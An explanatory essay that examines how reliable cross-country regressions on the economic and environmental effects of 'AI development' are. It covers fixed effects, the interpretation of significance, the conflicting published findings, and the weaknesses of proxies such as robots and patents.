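# How reliable are cross-country regressions on the effects of "AI development"?

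## How a cross-country AI regression works

A cross-country regression on artificial intelligence estimates how a national outcome, such as carbon dioxide emissions or productivity, varies with a measure of each country's "AI development". This measure is usually a proxy, commonly industrial robots or patents, because nobody can measure AI development directly. The regression uses panel data, which are repeated observations of the same countries over several years. Economists have long used the same method to study trade, schooling and investment.

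Two published studies show how these regressions vary. *Artificial intelligence and environmental sustainability* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates robots to the "load capacity factor", the ratio of a country's biological capacity to its ecological footprint. Its panel has 961 observations between 1993 and 2023 from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Implications of AI innovation on economic growth* (Gonzales, 2023) relates AI patents to growth in income per person in 122 countries, using five-year periods between 1970 and 2019.

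### The equation

Most of these studies estimate some version of one equation:

outcome(i,t) = b × AI(i,t) + controls(i,t) + country effect(i) + year effect(t) + error(i,t)

The letter i stands for a country and t for a year, so outcome(i,t) might be Germany's emissions in 2015, and AI(i,t) the number of robots in Germany that year. The coefficient b, the number reported in the abstract, is the change in the outcome that the regression associates with a one-unit change in the AI variable, holding the other included variables fixed.

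Controls are other measured influences on the outcome, each with its own coefficient. Luo and colleagues include bank credit to the private sector, income from natural resources and GDP per person. The country effect is a constant for each country that absorbs whatever about that country does not change during the sample, such as its climate or coastline. The year effect is a constant for each year that absorbs shocks that hit all countries alike, such as a worldwide recession. Economists call the two together two-way fixed effects. The error is what remains. Software chooses b and all the other unknowns to minimize the sum of the squared errors.

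### Three countries and two years

The following numbers are invented. The AI variable is robots per 1,000 workers, and the outcome is tonnes of carbon dioxide per person.

| Country | Robots, 2010 | Robots, 2020 | Change | Emissions, 2010 | Emissions, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| B | 3 | 4 | +1 | 7.0 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| C | 6 | 11 | +5 | 12.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |

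A line fitted to all six points, with no country or year effects, slopes upward by 0.62 tonnes for each extra robot. This is unsurprising because C, the most industrial of the three countries, has more of both.

Country effects remove these lasting differences. The usual way to compute them is to subtract each country's own average from its figures, so that only movements around that average remain. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Improving the Interpretation of Fixed Effects Regression Results*, write the step as follows, where a bar marks a country's average over time:

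Y(i,t) − Ȳ(i) = b × [X(i,t) − X̄(i)] + [error(i,t) − average error(i)]

With only two years of data, this is equivalent to using the changes in the table. The levels, 1 robot in A and 11 in C, do not affect the estimate.

Year effects then remove what the countries have in common by subtracting the average change, which is +2 robots and −1.4 tonnes. This leaves A with −2 robots and +0.6 tonnes, B with −1 and +1.0, and C with +3 and −1.6. A's tonnes figure is positive because its emissions fell by 0.6 tonnes less than the average.

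The coefficient comes from these six leftover numbers. Multiplying each country's pair and adding the results gives (−2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 1.0) + (3 × −1.6) = −7.0. Squaring the robot figures and adding them gives 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. Dividing −7.0 by 14 gives b = −0.5. For each robot per 1,000 workers that a country added beyond the average, it cut its emissions by half a tonne more than the average.

The estimate has changed sign, from +0.62 to −0.5, with no new data. Country constants alone would give −0.59 and year constants alone +0.74. Kropko and Kubinec (2017), in *Why the Two-Way Fixed Effects Model Is Difficult to Interpret*, object that an estimate with both sets of constants is a complicated mixture of variation over time and variation between units, and so is hard to explain in plain words. The estimate in this example also depends heavily on one country, since without C the remaining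 two give b = +0.4.

### How much variation is left

In the example, including both sets of constants removes about 90 percent of the variation in robots, measured by squared distances from the mean. Mummolo and Peterson found similar losses when they re-ran published work in political science. In one study of how closely local newspaper markets match US congressional districts, adding fixed effects reduced the standard deviation of the main variable from 0.286 to 0.068, a drop of 76 percent.

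This matters when judging the size of an effect. The newspaper study reported a 28 percent increase in the chance that a voter recalls a representative's name when its variable moves from its lowest to its highest value, but hardly any district changes that much. For a shift of the size that typically remained after fixed effects, Mummolo and Peterson found an increase of 1.9 percentage points. They also surveyed 54 fixed-effects studies in two leading journals and found only one that reported the size of a typical shift within a unit. An AI study can easily apply their remedy by multiplying b by the standard deviation of the AI variable *after* removing the constants, and judging that product instead of the effect of, say, moving from Mexico's robot stock to Japan's.

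Real panels cover more than two years, so changes can be measured over gaps of different lengths. Ishimaru (2021), in *What Do We Get from Two-Way Fixed Effects Regressions?*, proves that the two-way estimate is identical to the estimate from a regression of changes on changes that pools every possible gap, from one year to the full length of the panel. With a single explanatory variable, b is a weighted average of the separate estimates for each gap. Controls that vary over time complicate the average, because b then also depends on the controls' own coefficients.

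The regression gives more weight to comparisons between years when the AI variable changes more between them. Robot stocks mostly rise, so comparisons of distant years tend to get more weight. If each country's robot series followed its own straight line for 31 years, Ishimaru's formula would give comparisons of years 21 apart 147 times the weight of comparisons of neighbouring years. Although the data are annual, the regression would in effect test whether countries that automated faster over two decades also had different changes in outcomes. The choice of gap can also change the estimate. In Ishimaru's application to US minimum wages, the standard estimate linked a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage to a statistically insignificant fall of 0.04 percentage points in net job creation. Using only gaps of one to five years made the estimated effect ten times larger.

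### Standard errors, t-values and stars

A different set of countries or years would have produced a somewhat different b. The standard error is an estimate of how much b would vary between such samples, and the t-value is the coefficient b divided by the standard error. For example, Gonzales reports a fixed-effects coefficient on AI patents of 0.264 with a standard error of 0.078, so the t-value is about 3.4.

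Stars show how often sampling variation alone would produce a t-value at least as far from zero as the one reported, if the true coefficient were zero and the assumptions behind the standard error held. In Gonzales's table, three stars mean less than 1 percent of the time, two stars less than 5 percent, and one star less than 10 percent. In a large sample, the 5 percent threshold is a t-value of about 2 in either direction.

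Small samples need a much larger t-value to reach statistical significance. In the three-country example, the standard error is 0.17 and the t-value is −2.9, which would be significant in a large sample. But the regression uses only six observations to estimate five numbers: three country constants, one year constant and b. That leaves one degree of freedom, so the t-value would have to be beyond ±12.7 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true b were zero, a t-value at least as far from zero as −2.9 would occur by chance about one time in five.

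Readers should also check what the brackets contain, since papers differ. Luo and colleagues put t-values there instead of standard errors, and use small letters in place of stars. Their main coefficient, −0.0334, appears once with a t-value of −8.18 and again with −3.28, because the second standard error is calculated with a formula that allows for errors that are correlated between countries and over time. That standard error is about two and a half times as large as the first.

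None of these figures shows that AI caused the outcome. Suppose that country C closed its coal plants in the 2010s for reasons that had nothing to do with robots. The arithmetic would still return −0.5. With a hundred countries like C in the data the standard error would shrink and the stars would appear, because more data make b more precise without making it any less wrong about robots. Fixed effects do not repair this, since, as the tutorial *High-Dimensional Fixed Effects Regression* points out, they remove only those confounders that stay constant over time. (A confounder is something that affects both AI development and the outcome and so makes them move together.)

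A high R² doesn't show how much AI matters either, because it measures the share of variation in the outcome that the whole equation accounts for. Luo and colleagues report an R² of 0.978, but nearly all of that probably comes from the country constants, which reproduce each country's average without using any data on AI.

### Logs and elasticities

Robot and patent counts vary enormously across countries, so most studies use their natural logarithms. Equal steps on a log scale are equal percentage changes, so going from 100 robots to 200 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

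If the outcome is also in logs, b is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the outcome associated with a 1 percent increase in the AI variable. If the elasticity of emissions with respect to robots is −0.05, a 1 percent increase in robots is associated with 0.05 percent lower emissions, and a doubling of robots with about 3.4 percent lower emissions.

Often only the AI variable is in logs. Gonzales's outcome is the annual growth rate in percent, so the coefficient of 0.264 for less advanced economies means that a doubling of AI patents per million people goes with growth that is 0.18 percentage points faster. Average growth in the data is 1.3 percent a year. Gonzales lets the slope differ for advanced economies by adding an interaction term, the product of log patents and an indicator for advanced economies. The point estimate for advanced economies is 0.168, but the difference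 between the two groups is not statistically significant in that regression.

Luo and colleagues add a squared term, which lets the slope change as the number of robots grows. Their estimates imply that more robots are associated with a worse environmental ratio up to a value of 6.14 on the log scale, and with a better one after that. That turning point is about 460 robots in the entire country, while the average observation in their data corresponds to roughly 4,400.

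### Where the data come from, and what a study costs

Data on outcomes and controls mostly come from international organisations. The World Bank's *World Development Indicators* hold 1,400 data series for 217 economies, many going back more than fifty years. Anyone can download the whole collection or fetch it with a program, and the World Bank's *Monitoring for the World Development Indicators* confirms that the licence permits free reuse.

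Robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's own association. The price sheet for the IFR's *World Robotics 2026* (2026) lists the report with database access at 2,500 euros. The database begins in 1993, which is why so many samples start then. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022) explains that robot suppliers report their deliveries voluntarily, national associations fill some of the gaps, and the IFR estimates the stock in use for every country except Japan by adding up the last twelve years of installations. Academic research has always been a secondary use of the data.

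The other common measure is the number of AI patents. Gonzales searched a public Google patent database for phrases such as "machine learning", "face recognition" and "virtual assistant", counted the matches by country, and took the remaining variables from the World Bank, the United Nations and the Penn World Table, which is also free.

After that, the work is mostly merging tables. Standard statistical packages, several of them free, can estimate a two-way fixed-effects regression with one line of code. The researcher doesn't have to run an experiment, field a survey or negotiate for company records, which studies of individual firms often require.

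AI has lowered the cost further. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, built a chain of AI agents that can fetch World Bank data, run fixed-effects panel regressions and draft the paper, while a person chooses the question and approves the result. Twelve of fourteen runs went from data to reviewed manuscript without other help, and language-model fees averaged $0.80 to $1.50 per run. The test datasets were surveys and historical records, not country panels. A project at the University of Zurich has produced 912 economics papers with no human author, according to *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026). *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a finding that 39 percent of economists regularly use AI agents that write and run code. It warns that such agents, like human researchers, can search through a vast number of possible models.

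### What can go wrong

Each part of the regression can fail separately:

1. The AI variable may measure something other than AI, such as the size of a country's car industry.
2. The outcome may answer a different question from the one in the title, and the controls may remove part of the effect or let in a new bias.
3. Something that changes over time may drive both AI and the outcome, or the outcome may drive AI.
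4. Past values of the variables, which many studies use to get around that problem, may suffer from it too.
5. Series that merely trend together may look related, and shocks that countries share may make the standard errors too small.
6. Authors and journals may favour the results that have stars or the expected sign.
7. The coefficient may not carry over to advanced AI, partly because year effects remove anything that AI does to all countries at once.

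## What the studies report about emissions and productivity

Published cross-country regressions give conflicting results on whether AI raises or lowers emissions and whether it has had any visible effect on productivity. Al-Nafrah (2025), in *The Two Tales of AI*, links AI to higher carbon dioxide emissions. Ngepah, Uche and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing climate change resiliency through artificial intelligence*, link it to lower emissions over almost the same years. Gonzales reports that countries with more AI patents grow faster, but Parteka and Kordalska (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, conclude that AI technology has played a negligible role in recorded productivity growth.

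| Study | Sample | Years | AI variable | Estimator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | OECD members | 1993–2023 | Industrial robots | Two-way fixed effects | Environmental ratio worsens, then improves |
| Al-Nafrah | 54 countries | 2013–2023 | Index of AI patents, investment, articles and strategies | Least squares, fixed effects, GMM and others | Higher emissions |
| Ngepah and colleagues | 47 countries | 2012–2021 | Not named in the abstract | Bayesian linear regression | Lower emissions |
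| Gonzales | Up to 122 countries | 1970–2019 | AI patents per million people | Least squares, fixed effects, Anderson–Hsiao, GMM | Faster growth |
| Parteka and Kordalska | Up to 57 countries | 1985–2016 | AI patents per worker | Fixed effects, with and without instruments | Near zero, mostly not significant |
| Parteka and Kordalska | Up to 63 countries | 1998–2017 | AI publications per worker | Fixed effects, with and without instruments | Faster productivity growth, mostly significant |

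An estimator is a rule for calculating the coefficient from the data. In this table, "least squares" means a regression without country constants. GMM, the generalized method of moments, is a family of estimators that in these studies mostly use past values of the variables as instruments. An instrument is a variable that shifts AI development and affects the outcome only through AI development. Anderson–Hsiao is an older method of the same kind that uses changes from one period to the next.

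### Fifteen earlier studies of AI and the environment

The literature review by Luo and colleagues lists 15 earlier studies. In seven, AI is associated with less environmental damage, and in three with more. Another three show an inverted U, in which emissions first rise with AI and then fall. One shows a threshold, and one has no statistically significant result.

Only eight of the 15 studies compare countries. Five of the others use Chinese data (three on cities and two on companies), one covers France, and one covers the world's fisheries. Of the eight, four show reductions. Their samples are OECD members plus the BRICS group of large emerging economies; developing economies in Asia; leading industrial users of AI; and 16 emerging countries. Two show increases, Al-Nafrah's and one on OECD members. The last two cover 81 and 60 countries and show an inverted U.

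The studies also use different outcome variables. Two of the four reductions are in the ecological footprint, the area of land and water needed to support a population's consumption, and a third is in the carbon footprint. Both increases and both inverted Us are for carbon emissions. Without the footprint studies, only one of the five country-panel results is a reduction, while two are increases and two are inverted Us.

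Luo and colleagues' labels for two of the studies are also debatable. They list the study of OECD and BRICS countries under reductions, but describe it as showing lower emissions "in later phases", after some initial energy costs. The threshold study, on Chinese cities, links AI to better sustainability both below and above its threshold, but less strongly above it.

The list is also incomplete. Luo and colleagues describe no search procedure, and they cite relevant studies that are not on the list. Their discussion of results mentions a 62-country study by Zhang, Wang and Li (2025) that also found an inverted U. They cite an international study of robots and the ecological footprint by Chen, Cheng and Lee (2022) only to justify using robots as a proxy.

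### Higher emissions or lower?

To avoid indirect proxies such as robots and internet use, Al-Nafrah measures AI with an index of "AI intensity" that combines several indicators of AI activity. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, sets the weights so that the index keeps as much of the indicators' variation as a single number can. The abstract of *The Two Tales of AI* mentions 56 countries, but the main regressions have 594 observations over 11 years, which works out to 54 countries.

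The outcome is tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, which averages 6.74. Without country constants, a one-unit rise in the index is associated with 0.374 more tonnes per person. Adding country constants cuts this to 0.108, and adding year constants cuts it to 0.103, with a standard error of 0.023. Nearly three quarters of the original association therefore came from differences between countries that persisted throughout the sample. For example, the United States and Canada invest heavily in AI and have high emissions, but their emissions were already high before 2013.

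The remaining association is statistically significant but modest, at about 1.5 percent of average emissions for each unit of the index. It is also hard to interpret because Al-Nafrah holds an energy index fixed. The energy variables in the dataset include fossil fuel use per person, so the coefficient may leave out much of any effect AI has through increased fuel use. The AI coefficient stayed positive and significant in further tests, including GMM, but the apparent benefit of environmental taxes and emissions trading did not hold up.

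Ngepah and colleagues studied 29 developed and 18 emerging economies and reported lower emissions in both groups, with a larger reduction in the developed economies. They called the effects significant but also "tenuous", and attributed the small size of the effects to low spending on AI tools that cut emissions.

The opposite signs are more likely to come from differences in the AI variable, the controls, or whether the equation includes country and year constants than from the period, the country group, or the Bayesian method. The two samples share nine years, and both mix rich and middle-income countries. Bayesian regression combines the data with prior assumptions about the coefficient, but unless those assumptions are strong, its estimate is close to the least squares estimate for the same equation and data.

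Researchers also disagree about the shape of the relationship. In the inverted-U studies, emissions rise and then fall as AI grows. Luo and colleagues' U-shaped result means the same thing, because a higher value of their environmental ratio is better. *The Two Tales of AI* reports the opposite pattern, with a threshold beyond which the environmental damage associated with AI gets worse, particularly in upper-middle-income countries. A government deciding whether to expand AI use would draw opposite conclusions from these two patterns.

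### AI patents and economic growth

Gonzales estimated the link between AI patents and growth with four estimators and several samples. The table below gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. Each coefficient is the difference in annual growth, in percentage points, associated with a one-unit increase in the log of AI patents per million people.

| Estimator | All countries, 1970–2019 | 1970–1994 only | 1995–2019 only | Advanced economies only | Less advanced economies only | All countries, annual data |
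|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.178 (0.067) | 0.113 (0.118) | 0.124 (0.085) | 0.223 (0.086) | 0.031 (0.073) | 0.181 (0.069) |
| Fixed effects | 0.264 (0.078) | 0.151 (0.130) | 0.207 (0.098) | 0.367 (0.116) | 0.087 (0.080) | 0.360 (0.113) |
| Anderson–Hsiao | 0.246 (0.089) | 0.142 (0.156) | 0.256 (0.104) | 0.354 (0.096) | 0.076 (0.122) | 0.359 (0.490) |
| GMM | 0.275 (0.152) | −0.186 (0.252) | 0.741 (0.371) | 0.299 (0.121) | 0.265 (0.208) | 0.426 (0.253) |

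Of these 24 coefficients, 23 are positive and 12 are significant at the 5 percent level. In the full sample, GMM gives almost the same coefficient as fixed effects but twice the standard error, so the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Gonzales also used the number of scientific publications cited in patents as an instrument. That gave a larger coefficient, 0.499, for 65 countries, again significant only at the 10 percent level.

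An estimate can lose statistical significance without the effect being smaller. The fixed-effects coefficients for Gonzales's two periods are 0.151 and 0.207, a difference well within their margins of error, although Gonzales concludes that AI's influence became more evident in the later period. The early sample has only 158 observations, against 388 in the later one. The GMM estimates show a big jump between the periods, but both are very imprecise.

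Gonzales describes the effect as more robust in advanced economies (those with average income above 10,000 dollars per person), based on separate regressions for each group. The all-country regression includes an interaction term, so the all-country coefficients in the table are the slopes for less advanced economies. Puzzlingly, with fixed effects, that slope is 0.264 and highly significant in the all-country regression but 0.087 and insignificant in the separate one.

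The GMM estimates also conflict. The joint regression implies a slope of only 0.048 for advanced economies, compared with 0.299 in the separate one. This is probably because a joint regression requires the controls and year effects to have the same coefficients in both groups, while separate regressions let them differ. Both approaches are defensible, but they support different conclusions about which countries benefit.

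### Patents against publications

Parteka and Kordalska study growth in output per hour worked. They describe their results as evidence of a "productivity paradox", in which technology advances quickly but measured productivity does not. In their simplest regression for OECD countries, the coefficient on AI patents is 0.003, with a standard error of 0.002.

Parteka and Kordalska's estimate of 0.003 and Gonzales's estimate of 0.264 are about the same size when expressed in the same units. Gonzales measures growth in percent, whereas Parteka and Kordalska measure it as a change in logs, so their 0.003 means 0.3 percentage points. Their estimate is less precise, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with both no effect and the effect that Gonzales reports.

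Their other specifications add little support for an effect. When they replaced each year's patents with an accumulated stock of AI patents, the coefficients for OECD countries in the basic regressions ranged from −0.5 to 0.1 percentage points. With further controls, such as schooling and trade openness, the range was 0.2 to 0.8, but none of these coefficients was statistically significant. They also controlled for total patents, because countries with many patents overall tend to have many AI patents (the correlation in their OECD data is 0.77). In the larger sample, this control reduced the coefficient on AI patents from 0.3 percentage points to zero. Gonzales included AI patents and total patents only in separate regressions, so the AI coefficient may partly reflect a country's general inventiveness.

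The two studies also count different things as AI patents. Using a phrase search, Gonzales counted 849,752 for China, the most of any country, and 259,844 for the United States between 1970 and 2019, or about 5,200 a year. Parteka and Kordalska used OECD data that combine keywords with patent classification codes, and kept only inventions filed with at least two patent offices. That leaves fewer than 3,700 applications in 2016 for all OECD countries combined.

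Parteka and Kordalska then replaced patents with scientific publications on AI, keeping the same outcome and equation. Most of the coefficients were positive and significant. In OECD countries, the coefficient on the accumulated stock of publications was 0.024 (standard error 0.005). This implies that doubling the stock is associated with productivity growth 1.7 percentage points faster each year. Average growth in their OECD data is 2.5 percent, so an effect that large is hard to believe for academic papers on AI. Controlling for publications in all fields reduced the coefficient to 0.014, which suggests that the original estimate partly captures the strength of a country's research system.

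Parteka and Kordalska suggest that publications capture a wider range of AI innovation than patents do. That is possible, but publications may instead capture more work that has nothing to do with AI.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The clearest evidence suggests that the results depend on the proxy for AI. When Parteka and Kordalska switched from patents to publications and changed little else, the estimated association went from nearly zero to large and positive. The patent result stayed weak when they limited it to 1996–2016, roughly the years their publication data cover, so the choice of period is not a good explanation for the difference.

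The choice of estimator mostly affects the size and precision of a result, not its sign. Al-Nafrah's coefficient fell by nearly three quarters but remained positive, and all but one of Gonzales's coefficients were positive. This is only mildly reassuring, because each study uses the same AI variable and similar controls with every estimator. If the variable or the controls are flawed, all the estimates can be wrong in the same direction.

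Luo and colleagues explain the mixed findings on the environment by saying that AI's effects are "context-dependent" and vary with country, level of development and type of industry. *The Two Tales of AI* offers a similar explanation, in which strict environmental policy, a diverse energy mix and good digital infrastructure reduce the damage. These explanations are plausible, since a data centre on a coal-fired grid causes more emissions than one on hydropower, and a factory with dirty machinery has more to gain from automation.

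Studies of the same context often disagree, which suggests that context is not the main explanation for the conflicting results. For OECD members, Zhang and Chen (2025) report that AI raises emissions, while Luo and colleagues report an environmental ratio that gets worse and then better. For industrial robots in Chinese cities, Luo, Pu and Zhao (2025) link robots to lower emissions, while Liu, Yang and Zhang (2024) find an inverted U, in which emissions rise and then fall as robot use increases.

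The listed studies report an increase in emissions in the OECD and reductions in 16 emerging countries and in developing Asia. A curved relationship between AI and emissions could in principle reconcile some of these results. If emissions rose with AI at first and then fell, however, a straight-line regression would show increases in countries at an early stage and reductions in those further along, which is closer to the opposite of the reported pattern. Separating the effects of context and method would require applying the same equation, with the same AI variable and outcome, to several groups of countries. Gonzales did this for growth, and the result still depended on whether the groups were estimated in one regression or separately.

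### What a count of signs can show

The 15 listed studies support fairly well the conclusion that researchers can obtain either sign from published methods and real data, so the sign in any single paper should not settle the question. Seven studies report that AI lowers emissions and three report that it raises them, but that count does not show that AI probably lowers emissions. If ten studies each had an even chance of either sign, a split at least this lopsided would occur about a third of the time. For the six country comparisons with a simple sign, a split of four to two or wider would occur more than two thirds of the time.

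Even this calculation wrongly treats the studies as independent. Many of the samples include the same countries. The inverted-U results for 60, 62 and 81 countries all come from teams that include Q. Wang and R. Li, so their agreement may reflect shared habits in choosing data and controls. Only one of the 15 studies reports no significant result, which may be due more to what researchers submit and journals accept than to the effects of AI.

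A count of existing studies also covers only the outcomes that researchers chose to measure. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026), a systematic review of 1,291 studies, found that 72 percent of the environmental studies focused narrowly on energy use and carbon dioxide emissions, and only 11 percent considered systemic effects.

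The main problem with counting significant results is that it ignores the size and precision of the estimates. A reviewer who sorted papers by statistical significance would record Gonzales as a positive result and Parteka and Kordalska's basic patent regression as a null one, although the two coefficients are nearly equal. Converting estimates to common units and comparing their standard errors avoids this mistake, and is easy for patents and growth. The emissions studies are much harder to compare this way because a unit of Al-Nafrah's index can't be converted into a number of robots.

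## What stands in for "AI development"

Studies of "AI development" measure it with robots, patents, scientific publications, software projects, venture investment, business surveys or an index that combines several indicators. Each proxy reflects some part of AI but also something else, such as the strength of a country's universities.

### Industrial robots

Robot counts are a popular proxy because the IFR's data cover many countries over a long period. Luo and colleagues add one to each country's robot stock and take the natural logarithm. Adding one keeps countries without robots in the sample, since zero has no logarithm.

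The machines in these counts need not contain any AI. The IFR uses the definition of an industrial robot in ISO 8373, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization. This definition covers any automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that can serve several purposes, has at least three programmable axes and works in industrial automation. A welding arm that repeats a path an engineer programmed in 1995 qualifies. The standard's general definition of "robot" is closer to AI because it requires "a degree of autonomy", meaning some ability to act on sensing without human intervention. The standard lists perception, reasoning and planning algorithms as examples of technology that can increase this autonomy, but doesn't require them. It puts surgical robots and cleaning robots in separate categories.

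Luo and colleagues defend the proxy by arguing that robotics is one of the main areas in which firms apply AI, so more robots mean more AI in use. This argument is partly convincing for recent years. But Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, a statistical summary of 1,849 estimates from 85 studies, treats AI-based robots as a new development that could greatly widen the range of tasks firms can automate. If AI-based robots are new, most of the robots in a sample that begins in 1993 were not AI-based, but the stock figure counts both kinds.

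Authors who use the measure concede part of this. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that robots capture AI applied in production but not all forms of AI across sectors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use robot density in 282 Chinese cities in *Has the development of artificial intelligence promoted urban pollutant and carbon emission reduction?* They write that it reflects only the level of automation in manufacturing and leaves out AI such as smart grids, transport systems and building management, but they still draw a conclusion about AI.

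The mismatch also affects how authors explain their results. Luo and colleagues attribute the early environmental harm in their U-shaped curve to building data centres and high-performance computers, and the later improvement to smart grids, intelligent transport and better supply chains. A count of factory robots measures none of these directly. Calling robots AI is also a choice, since *Industrial robots and carbon emission reductions in global value chains* uses data from the same federation but calls the variable "industrial robots".

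### Patents, publications and software projects

AI patents measure invention, so a country whose firms all subscribed to foreign AI software could have very high AI use and no AI patents. Companies also differ in how readily they patent, since they can keep software secret or publish it openly. The count depends heavily on the search rule too, as the gap between Gonzales's phrase search and the stricter OECD data shows. The main attraction of patent data is its coverage, which in Gonzales's case is 122 countries over fifty years.

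Publications measure research, which is a step further from the use of AI. *Dynamic Linkages among Carbon Emissions, Artificial Intelligence, Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2024) covers 14 East Asian and Pacific countries from 2000 to 2023. It considers AI specialists, patents and investment, but uses publications because data were uneven across countries. It argues that publications show each country's intentions and progress in adopting AI. In one regression, a 1 percent increase in the measure goes with 0.17 percent higher carbon dioxide emissions, and the paper concludes that the more a country integrates AI, the more vulnerable its environment becomes. The paper also treats AI as a proxy for digitalisation, so publications end up standing in for digital technology as a whole.

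Yin, Wen and Chang (2023), in *Going green with artificial intelligence*, count AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their data cover 62 economies from 2011 to 2020 and come from the OECD, which splits each project between countries by their share of the contributions. When a country had no figure for a year, Yin and colleagues entered zero, assuming it had most likely started no new AI projects. The measure captures open software development well, but it misses private code and provides little information about who uses the software.

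In long samples, much of the data is also older than the technology being studied. Yin and colleagues date the breakthroughs in AI to the deep-learning algorithms of 2006 and the large datasets available from 2012. They criticise an earlier study of German regions because its data, for 2005–2015, mostly predate the second of these. By that standard, 19 of the 31 years in Luo and colleagues' sample and 42 of the 50 in Gonzales's are too early. Researchers were already working on AI when these samples begin, in 1993 and 1970, but a coefficient from the early years mostly reflects older software and pre-programmed machines. Luo and colleagues' data include only one full year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

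### Venture investment and composite indices

To measure venture investment in AI, the money that private investors put into young AI companies, data providers decide which companies count as AI firms, add up the funding rounds they know about, and usually assign each round to the country where the company has its headquarters. The total reflects investors' expectations about future products, but it omits established companies' internal spending on AI and most public funding. A single large deal can multiply a small country's figure from one year to the next. Researchers often use this measure as one part of an index, as Al-Nafrah does for 2013–2023.

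The argument for using an index is that no single indicator covers every side of AI. *Does Globalization Influence the Nonlinear Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Sustainability?* (2026) makes this argument against using robot density, patent counts or local policy initiatives alone. Its own index covers 62 countries from 2000 to 2022 and combines indicators of AI-related technologies, information and communication infrastructure, and government support. The data come from the IFR, the World Bank and a United Nations survey of online government services. The paper fills gaps in the data by interpolation, which estimates missing values from those around them and so may make the series look smoother than the true values were.

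Principal component analysis then sets the weights, giving more weight to indicators that move together, whether or not they measure AI. Suppose an index has three indicators: robots, broadband and online government. Broadband and online government have a correlation of 0.8, because richer countries have more of both, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with robots. The index then has a correlation of 0.91 with broadband and with online government, but only 0.56 with robots. It mainly measures digital development, so if a regression shows lower emissions where the index is high, this may be an effect of broadband or of income.

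The technique works better when every indicator measures AI use. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to seven adoption rates from the same business survey, so the index describes firms' use of AI whatever the weights.

### Business surveys and usage data

That survey comes from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and covers about 157,000 businesses with at least ten people. Cette and colleagues use the 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 waves. Eurostat asks each firm which of seven technologies it uses: text mining, speech recognition, natural language generation, image recognition, machine learning, process automation or decision support, and autonomous robots. In 2025 Eurostat added generative AI as an eighth.

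The usual adoption rate is the share of firms that use at least one AI technology. A firm where one employee transcribes meetings with a speech-recognition tool counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. The rate therefore doesn't rise when firms that already use AI start using it more, and it can't rise any further once every firm uses some form of AI.

Cette and colleagues partly address this by also measuring the share of firms that use three or more technologies. Averaged across countries and industries, this share rose from about 3 percent in 2021 to about 15 percent in 2025, though adding an eighth technology accounts for part of the increase. A firm that runs its whole business on one machine-learning system still falls below the threshold, however, because the measure counts only how many different technologies a firm uses.

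Respondents may also find the categories hard to tell apart. In 2025, about 20 percent of firms reported using natural language generation but only about 15 percent reported using generative AI, even though Eurostat's description of generative AI includes systems that write text on request.

Despite these faults, the survey is useful for judging robots as a proxy because its questions are about AI itself. Autonomous robots are the least widely used technology in the survey, and their use is concentrated in vehicle manufacturing and oil refining. Firms using three or more AI technologies are most common in IT services, publishing and broadcasting, and telecommunications, which have few industrial robots. Countries also rank differently on robots and AI use. Italy and France have far larger robot stocks than Denmark or Finland, but in 2025 fewer than 10 percent of Italian and French firms used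 three or more AI technologies, compared with more than 20 percent of Danish and Finnish firms. Country effects would remove lasting differences like these, so the ranking alone doesn't show that changes in robots and changes in AI use are unrelated.

Surveys are hard to use in a country panel because they are recent and differ between countries. *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (2023) uses official surveys from 11 countries, taken between 2017 and 2021. Each records AI use as yes or no, but definitions vary, so Calvino and Fontanelli ran the same analysis separately in each country instead of pooling the firms. *Do Sectoral AI Adoption Rates Reduce Carbon Intensity?* uses adoption rates for EU industries from 2021 to 2023, a period for which Cette and colleagues list only two survey waves.

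AI providers have the most direct records of use, and some now publish them. Anthropic, for example, has released figures by country for its Claude models since 2025. Unlike a yes-or-no survey question, such records can show how much people use a system and for what tasks. But they cover only one company's customers, so they understate AI use wherever people prefer a competitor or the company doesn't offer its service. The series is also so short that it contains very little change over time within each country, which a regression with country effects relies on.

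### How random error shrinks the estimate

All of these measures contain errors, and the simplest kind to analyse is random error. Suppose the outcome depends on a country's true AI use, with β as the true effect:

outcome = β × true AI + other influences

The researcher only observes a measure with an error in it:

measured AI = true AI + error

With one explanatory variable, the least squares coefficient is the covariance of measured AI and the outcome, divided by the variance of measured AI. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and covariance is the average product of two variables' distances from their means.) If the error is unrelated to true AI and to the other influences, it adds nothing to the covariance, which remains β × var(true AI) as long as true AI is also unrelated to those influences. It does add to the variance in the denominator. In a large sample, therefore:

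b = β × var(true AI) / [var(true AI) + var(error)]

The estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by the share of the measure's variance that comes from true differences in AI development. If true AI development has a variance of 90 and the measurement error has a variance of 10, that share is 90 percent, and a true effect of −0.5 is estimated as −0.45.

Fixed effects make this worse. In the three-country example earlier, country and year constants removed about 90 percent of the variation in robots. If they remove the same share of the variation in true AI, its variance falls from 90 to 9. An error drawn independently for each country and year has no lasting country differences or common shocks to remove, so nearly all of it remains. In a panel of 31 countries and 31 years, the size of Luo and colleagues', the error variance would fall only from 10 to about 9.4. True AI would then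 make up 49 percent of the remaining variation in the measure, and the estimate would shrink to −0.24.

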